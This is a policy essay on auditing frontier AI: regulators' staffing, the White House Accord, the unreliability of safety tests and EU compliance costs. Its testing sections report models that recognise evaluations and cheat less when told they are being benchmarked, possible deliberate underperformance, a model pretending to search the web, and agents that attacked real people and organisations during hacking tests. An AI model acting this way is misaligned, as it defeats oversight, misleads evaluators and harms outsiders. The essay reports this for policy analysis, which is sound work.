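Regulators in other industries have already decided which checks to do themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to find out what those decisions had in common. Eight are American and cover aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

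They scored each industry as high, medium or low on seven factors. Four make up what they call criticality: the harm to outsiders, how uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the skills an auditor needs, and public attention.

The researchers based the scores on proxies. For example, they judged the uncertainty of the risk by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still under development. They measured public attention by counting Google News results, and information sensitivity by how governments classify the documents.

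The Herfindahl index measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. The AI score is based on assumed market shares of 25% for each of two firms and 12.5% for each of four, which gives 2 × 625 + 4 × 156.25 = 1,875. Nuclear power scored 1,500 and medical equipment 191. Unlike the AI score, most of the others come from census data.

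Counting high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, they got these averages across the factors:

| Regime | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 |
| Aviation | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids and of defence contractors | 1.86 each |
| Financial securities | 1.50 |
| Company accounts and radio devices | 1.43 each |
| Advanced AI | 1.70 to 2.86 |

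Public bodies were more involved where failures would be more serious and where a few companies held more of the market. In aviation, they help write the rules, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies mainly check the auditors. This makes sense because there are a huge number of different devices and a faulty one rarely causes a death.

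Stein and colleagues turned this into a procedure for deciding who should audit AI. The first step is to assess how critical the audit is, the second is to identify who has or could build the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, and the third is to choose the auditor who fits. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings or to dangerous information. Private auditors could handle company governance, most security checks and standard benchmarks, under public supervision.

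This is a sensible division, but the evidence for it is weaker than the scores make it seem. The researchers say they did not measure whether any regime was effective. They assumed that a regime works best when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry, then described which auditors each industry had. Aviation is among the regimes with the most public involvement, yet the FAA missed the problem with MCAS. The scores for AI range from below those for power grids to above those for nuclear plants, so they can't settle whether AI belongs with the industries that governments inspect closely. Readers who already think AI could cause a catastrophe will find the recommendation convincing, but others will put AI near the bottom of the range.

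They also estimated how many people a public body would need. They took the number of American officials involved in auditing each industry and scaled it to the size of the American generative AI industry, then $25 billion a year:

| Regime | Actual staff | Scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
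| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |

From this they concluded that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of auditors, most of them technical specialists if the public body tests the models itself. They call the figures a rough first estimate, and the nuclear row shows why, since it multiplies 40 people by more than 30. Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of testing, because a model doesn't have to be tested twice when its sales double. Their estimate that investigating a single threat takes up to a dozen people is probably more useful. At that rate, testing six developers' models for five threats could require 360 people if every developer released a model at the same time, or far fewer if the releases were spread out.

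Actual government teams are much smaller. The European Commission had an evaluation unit of 36 staff when it gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The British and American testers

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Companies give it access voluntarily, sometimes before release. It has no power to demand access to a model or to block its release.

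The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the Commerce Department that can't block a release either. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models before and after release. Later that year it tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute.

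Voluntary testing can still lead to improvements. In 2025, CAISI's staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But it had a strong incentive to do so, because the flaws put its own customers at risk. A harder test of the arrangement would be a case where government staff found a profitable model too dangerous to release and the company disagreed.

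*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, described problems with CAISI's funding, leadership and transparency. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Even if it spent all of that on salaries of $200,000, it could employ only 50 people and would have nothing left for computing. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

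Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in supervising CAISSI, and that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. Their account is consistent with an earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

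Critics fear that political staff could change or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. The industry has influence, and AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. Neither report shows that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if somebody did because the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

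Secrecy also affects the cyber testing that Trump's June order set up. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked him to release the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There is much less reason to hide who reviews a model and how they decide than to hide the test questions.

A government institute is independent of developers, who can't dismiss its staff, but not of politicians, who can move the staff, cut their budget or stop them from publishing. Such interference is easier at the American centre because the Commerce Department created it without a statute of its own. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation by a set date, with the dangerous details removed. Neither change would require giving the centre power to block a model.

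### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

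1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also supposed to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

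Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. It had no deadlines at first. After a meeting with the companies in early December, the White House published some, which are listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
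| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor deadline also falls a month before the company has to have any minimum standards to audit. The auditor might spend that month helping to write the standards, but it would then be judging its own advice.

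The accord doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could both keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it omits the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but her criticism is correct. New York City's rule on hiring software excludes auditors with a stake in the tool, but the accord has no such exclusion, even for audits of models that could help someone build a weapon.

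The government hasn't explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises, according to ABC News. Trump has said he may create a ten-person board to police AI safety. If he does, the board could ask each company to publish who audits it, what the audit covers, how much it pays the auditor, and what other work the auditor does for it. The companies would still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest that Duflo and her co-authors found in Gujarat would remain, but outsiders could see which companies had chosen a lenient auditor.

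## Whether the law should require tests that are still unreliable

Even an honest, independent auditor can't learn more about a model than the available tests can measure. If a legislature ordered developers to prove that their models would never help a terrorist, none of them could do it. Officials would then have to ban every model or accept inadequate evidence. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the lack of reliable safety tests was already limiting what lawmakers could require of companies.

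A good test also achieves little if nobody has to run it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But the institute's early access to new models depends on companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this access has been under threat. Someone also has to act on the result. The bias audits under New York City's law use a clear formula, but the law attaches no consequence to a terrible ratio.

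Tests can also become unavailable. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after it had tightened internet controls and begun monitoring tests as they ran. If a law had required those tests before every release, developers would have had to wait, or officials would have had to waive the requirement.

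### Tests with known answers

Some AI tests, such as accuracy tests for scan-reading software, are already reliable enough to require. Testers can usually find out from a biopsy or a later scan whether a tumour was there. They can also calculate how much chance might have affected the result. If the software finds 90 of 100 tumours, its true rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If it finds 900 of 1,000, the range narrows to 88–92%, so a regulator who wants more precision can ask for more scans.

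Medical imaging software often does worse at a hospital unlike those in the test, but testers can measure the difference by collecting scans from that hospital. The software also receives the same kind of image in a test as in clinical use, and there is no reason to expect it to behave differently.

Tests of frontier models have few of these advantages. Nobody can look up whether a model would have helped cause an epidemic. A test conversation may look quite unlike a real one, and the model may detect the difference.

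### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. They calculated how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A model that guessed would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

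Even this measurement depends on how the testers set it up. Using a standard set of questions, instead of choosing the best ones for each model, lowered scores by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap in scores between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the study.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which OpenAI published in November, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models working as agents on long tasks in which they ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated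 purpose was right or wrong.

It can also make a model look safer. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an incentive to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single task, and its author calls the results very tentative. They may also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added sentence hinted at what the test was measuring.

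Developers know that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested, but they haven't published enough for outsiders to correct for it. Anthropic reported that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. One outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). That refusal was honest, but a law requiring an evaluator's certificate before release would put a lot of pressure on later evaluators not to refuse.

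### What the scores predict

Test scores are useful to a regulator only if they predict what a model will do after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked this for OpenAI's models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. One of OpenAI's usual tests consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden output rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 with a new model. This test had predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as many as guessing would.

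The researchers also took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases. The simulated conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of them as tests, roughly the same as for real conversations. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%, often because of clues such as exam-style questions.

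The researchers' result for the old method is fairly convincing because they work at OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate the failings of its own tests. They also report that, across 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the new method had no clear advantage over assuming that nothing would change. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, and the actual figure was 35.2. Rare disasters are even harder to predict, because a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. The method therefore works best for common misbehaviour, while many people want testing laws mainly because of rare catastrophes.

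Many published tests have more basic problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only about half of the articles presenting them discussed whether the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and nearly all had at least one weakness. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is real or due to chance. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which scores on an identically worded science exam varied across ten runs. Changing the wording or giving the model tools can change scores even more.

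Many of these benchmarks lack what social scientists call construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how to check for it. If two exams both measure mathematical skill, a model that beats the average on one should usually beat it on the other, and the two scores should be more closely related to each other than to scores on tests of other skills. A regulator needs this kind of evidence because no test can include every dangerous task. If a model's score on one biology test doesn't help predict its score on another, it is also of little use for judging the risk of a real attack. The review of 445 benchmarks covered academic articles, though, so it can't show how good the private tests of companies and governments are.

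### The case for waiting

This evidence supports an argument against compulsory tests for frontier models. A compulsory test costs money and delays products, which is worthwhile only if its result reflects how dangerous a model is. Current tests don't measure this well enough. A bad test may be worse than none, because people become less careful once a model passes and developers learn to pass the test without making their models safer.

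Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco focus on that last danger in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. In a measurement trap, people start to aim for the measure instead of the thing it was meant to track, as when schools teach to the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. AI developers have also let test questions into their training data by accident, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4. Gasser and colleagues argue that the trap is worse with AI because a model can adapt to a test without anyone deciding to cheat.

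Gasser and colleagues exaggerate how automatically models adapt to tests. Training can adapt a model to a test only if the developer trains it on that test or a similar one, so a regulator can slow the process by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. Their wider point still holds, since the models that Li and colleagues studied could recognise tests in general. Gasser and colleagues want governments to keep measuring, and they want institutions whose main job is to check whether the measurements are still meaningful.

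Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence object to testing regimes for a different reason. They think these regimes let a company build any system it likes until someone else proves the system dangerous, when the company should have to prove it safe. They also think that evaluators who depend on companies for access lend those companies credibility. The objection about the burden of proof is serious, but it applies mainly to treating a pass as permission, and a law can require tests without doing that.

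### What a weak test can still do

Failing a poor test may be strong evidence that a model is dangerous, even if passing it is weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches only half of them and wrongly fails 18 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 68 models that fail, 50 are dangerous, so a failure raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 74%. Of the 932 that pass, 50 are dangerous, so a pass lowers that chance only to about 5%.

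This works only if false alarms are rare. They should be rare in hacking tests, because a model is very unlikely to break into a well-built test network by accident. False alarms are a greater concern in tests of a model's behaviour, because all six of Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in tests than in real use. A law could therefore treat a failed hacking test as grounds for restricting a model, and a failed behaviour test as grounds for an investigation. It could also forbid companies to advertise a pass as proof of safety, to reduce false assurance.

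Another reason not to wait is that a requirement can prompt people to develop better tests. American regulators got a wider range of crash-test dummies when they decided to protect smaller people, and an AI company that can't release a model without a credible biology test has a good reason to fund one. But Europe's late standards show that a legal deadline doesn't guarantee anyone will know how to build a test in time.

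Britain has chosen to develop the methods first. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't seeking to mandate anything. This approach avoids writing a bad test into law, but developers can ignore good practice in the meantime.

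### Requiring the assumptions instead of a score

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers who use test results to argue that a model is safe to list and justify each assumption behind those results. This requirement doesn't depend on trustworthy test scores. Outside experts would review the list, and the developer would publish it unless doing so would help attackers.

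Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind tests of an existing model. Take the invented trial in which amateurs with a model's help tried to solve a harmless laboratory problem:

- **The developer has considered all the relevant threats.** The trial recruited amateurs, so it would miss a model that helps an experienced biologist past one last obstacle.
- **The practice task is a good substitute for the dangerous one.** Failure at the harmless problem is reassuring only if nobody could make the weapon without being able to solve that problem too. If there is an easier route to the weapon, the trial proves little.
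- **The testers got the most out of the model.** A determined attacker might spend months learning to use it, and the model might deliberately underperform in the trial.

They list seven more assumptions behind predictions about future models. One is that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, with enough training in between for someone to notice and stop. They think nobody can currently justify that assumption.

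Under their rule, development and certain kinds of deployment should stop in either of two situations:

1. The tests show a high enough probability that the model is dangerous, or that future models will be dangerous before adequate security is in place.
2. The developer doesn't supply the assumptions and justifications, or the reviewers find them inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers must judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

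A developer could therefore have to stop without failing any test, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the campaigners want. Barnett and Thiergart still think that developers should run tests whose assumptions they can't justify, because the results are informative, but that they shouldn't use those results to argue that a model is safe.

The rule would be hard to adopt because it would be so strict in practice. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about deliberate misuse, but they see no way at present to justify several of the assumptions about AI systems that cause harm on their own. A regulator who applied the rule literally would probably have to halt the development of the most capable models. Some people would welcome that, but most legislatures wouldn't vote for it. Legislatures could instead adopt a milder version, in which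 the reviewers publish their opinion and an unfavorable one restricts how the company may release the model.

A milder version might produce pages of legal boilerplate, though. One way to prevent this is to make developers commit to predictions that can be checked. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies state before release how often they expect each kind of misbehaviour, then publish the real figures. After a few releases, outsiders could see whose assumptions had held up. Barnett and Thiergart warn that there may not be many generations of models before a dangerous one, so the sooner companies start keeping this record, the more useful it will be.

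### Laws that expect a test to go out of date

Suppose a law requires a particular hacking test, and six months later researchers show that new models can tell when they are being given it. How quickly the requirement can be updated depends on how the legislature wrote the law.

| Legal design | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Review at fixed intervals | Someone has to ask whether the test still works | The test can be useless until the next review, and the reviewers may change nothing |
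| Expiry date | A bad test disappears even if nobody acts | A good test can disappear too, and a company that dislikes it only has to delay its renewal |
| Automatic use of a standard's latest version | The law keeps up without a new vote | A private committee can change what companies must do |
| Standing expert taskforce | Specialists can respond between reviews | The taskforce may be slow, short of staff or too trusted |
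| Monitoring after release | Officials learn what the model does in real use | They may learn it only after somebody is hurt |

Gasser and colleagues suggest several warning signs for reviewers, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that all score about the same, and test gains without real-world improvement. They also recommend using several measures that constrain one another. For a hiring tool, these could be how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still performs well with applicants from other settings. A company that trained its tool to do well on one of these measures would risk a visible drop in another.

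Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to have an expiry date. Letting only the procedure expire, while keeping the duty to test, would be safer. Once a procedure expired, the developer would have to propose a substitute and defend it to the regulator, so nobody could escape testing by blocking a renewal.

It is hard to arrange for a law to adopt new editions of a standard automatically. When an American federal agency writes a private standard into a rule, only the edition it approved counts, and the agency must issue another rule to adopt a later one. In the EU, the Commission likewise has to cite each new edition of a harmonised standard. Both systems are slower than automatic updating, but they keep a public official responsible for each change. A legislature could speed up the process by letting a new edition take effect after, say, 90 days unless the regulator objects.

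The taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed for the EU would update the standards every 12 months, or sooner if someone raised a well-founded alarm. It would also approve outside evaluators and check the methods and results of evaluations, both before and after release. They acknowledged that the taskforce might not match industry salaries and that the need for consensus could slow it down. Too much procedure could also deter new evaluators, and official standards could convince people that the risks were under control. Even so, a taskforce seems the best fit for frontier models, because a test can fail at any time and it takes a specialist to notice.

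Monitoring after release is the best check on the other designs. Researchers uncovered Volkswagen's cheating by measuring exhaust from cars on real roads, and the EU later added road tests to its laboratory ones. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices file a plan in advance for how they will change the software after approval and test each change. For AI in general, monitoring is still less developed than testing before release, according to a US government report from March 2026 that Gasser and colleagues describe. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent some harms. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it can't recall model weights that people have downloaded or a pathogen that someone has released.

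## What administration and enforcement cost and achieve

Monitoring an AI system after release produces reports, and someone has to read each one and decide how to respond. Much of the work behind a testing requirement is like this. It takes public money and companies' time, and officials can do a lot of it without making any product safer.

### What the officials do

Suppose a firm wants to sell its hiring tool in the EU in 2028. It first registers the tool in the EU database, giving its purpose and the countries where it is on sale. Officials need the register because they can't inspect products they don't know about. But a firm can describe software that rejects applicants as "recruitment support", and if nobody questions such entries, the database is of little use.

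The national authority can then ask for the firm's technical file, which describes the tool, its data and its tests. A good reviewer checks whether the results support the firm's claims, for instance whether the applicants in the test resemble the ones the tool will rank. Checking only that the file has a section called "Accuracy" is much quicker, and a reviewer with 200 files to close by the end of the month will be tempted to stop there.

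If information is missing, the authority requests it. A narrow request, such as one for the results for women over 50, is easier to answer and check than a vague one, which may lead the firm to send more pages than the authority has time to read.

Inspectors can check whether a company's documents are true by running the tool or talking to the engineers. They may see only what the company has prepared, so it helps if employees can speak up. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission reserves the right to interview staff when it investigates companies it oversees, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

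Under the AI Act, a national authority can also let a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives. A hospital might need such an exemption in an epidemic. The exemption is supposed to be temporary, but an authority that keeps renewing it without asking about the assessment has in effect dropped the requirement.

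A company that disagrees with a decision can appeal. Officials make mistakes, and a wrongly blocked product could bankrupt a small firm. The prospect of an appeal also gives officials a reason to write down their evidence. But long appeals favour companies that can afford the lawyers, and a two-year court case could outlast a frontier model's commercial life. An agency afraid of losing may also pursue only easy cases, such as missing forms.

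### Staff and budgets

The public bodies that oversee or test frontier models are small. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds. Many of the others do other work, because the Commission also expects the office to promote AI innovation.

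Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year. In the United States, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $11.0 million, while a letter from Members of the U.S. House (2026) puts it at $10 million. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work.

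| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | £66 million |
| CAISSI | Some of NIST's 93 AI positions | $11.0 million |
| Aviation safety branch of the US Federal Aviation Administration (2024) | More than 7,000 | About $1.7 billion |

The aviation branch has roughly 150 times CAISSI's budget, but it also inspects airlines, licenses pilots and can ground aircraft, while CAISSI only tests and advises. Of the three AI bodies, only the EU office can order a company to do anything.

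All three may grow. The Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027, and Fortune reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 new staff joined the safety unit, it would have only about half that many.

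Money alone may not give regulators the staff they need. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes an office with well over 100 responsibilities and important leadership posts unfilled, including the head of the safety unit. The people it needs can usually earn far more at the companies they would supervise.

An agency could pay for more staff by charging AI developers. In fiscal year 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. Three such fees from frontier developers would more than double CAISI's budget. An agency that depends on fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Fixing the fee by law, so that a company owes it whatever the agency decides, reduces that risk.

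### What compliance costs a company

The best-known estimate of what the AI Act costs comes from the Commission's impact assessment of April 2021. The Commission assumed that an average high-risk system costs €170,000 to supply. Meeting the Act's requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together these would raise the provider's costs by 5% to 9%. The organisation using the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

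The Commission took much of its data from a study it had paid for, by Andrea Renda and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. Their figure for one system was much higher:

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
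| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

That is about 17% of €170,000. The Commission's number was lower partly because it counted human oversight as a cost to users and deducted work that companies would do anyway. A developer of scan-reading software would measure its accuracy even without a law, so it makes sense not to count that work as a cost of the law. But it is hard to know how much to deduct, and the total can change by a factor of several depending on the answer.

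The largest cost, which neither total includes, is a quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a start-up with a single high-risk product, this could cost more than the product itself. A company with 50 such products would pay less than €7,000 per product for the set-up.

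Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the study to argue that the Act would be ruinous. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), he estimated that it would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He calculated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could face a bill of up to €400,000 for one high-risk system.

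Renda and two co-authors replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5–15% of the total, and only to companies that would otherwise do none of the required work. They added that many companies already had a quality management system. The three were defending their own study, but I think they were right about the total. Mueller's small-business example holds up better, because a company that starts from nothing has to pay the fixed cost.

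All of these figures are forecasts made in 2021, before legislators had finished the Act. The duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet compare the forecasts with what companies pay. The estimates also don't cover frontier models, because the Commission's original proposal had no rules for them.

Customers will probably pay part of the cost through higher prices. Large providers have an advantage because they can spread the fixed costs over more sales. The American state laws mostly avoid this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

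### Penalties and what officials have used

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing large parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, demand documents, and require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For these models, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts in the table.

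| Law | Largest fine | Power to take a product off the market | Publicly known fines or withdrawals by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Yes | None |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes | None; enforcement began in August |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes | None; the main duties have not begun |
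| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | None; the law starts in January 2027 |

Illinois's law also starts in January 2027, so for frontier models, almost everything we know about enforcement comes from the text of the laws. The Commission may have sent requests for information, since it doesn't have to announce them, and four months is a short time for an investigation. It could soon have several incidents to investigate. Two days before its powers began, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, as Fortune reported, and OpenAI had just disclosed a similar incident.

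The EU's fines are large enough to affect a company's decisions. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. In California it could owe $1 million for one violation, which is about ten minutes of its revenue, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine. California's penalties could add up over many violations, but a developer that releases a few models a year may not commit many.

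### How employers responded in New York City

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examines how employers responded to New York City's law on hiring software. In late 2023, 155 students searched for documents that 391 employers might have published under the law. They searched as determined job-seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

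They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some don't use such software, and others can say the law doesn't cover theirs because they give more weight to something else. Employers make that judgement themselves, and Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not reflect hiring for lower-paid jobs.

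The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the four-fifths mark in the federal guidelines. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that mark, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit but declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise a client not to publish, because the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

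Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies manage job applications with software, which often includes automated screening.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could hide a bad result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. It also selects 25 of another 100 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all of these were women, the true selection rate for women is 70 out of 200, or 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.70. Readers can't rule out this worst case from the published audit. Some employers also replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which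 made it hard to see whether a tool had improved. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

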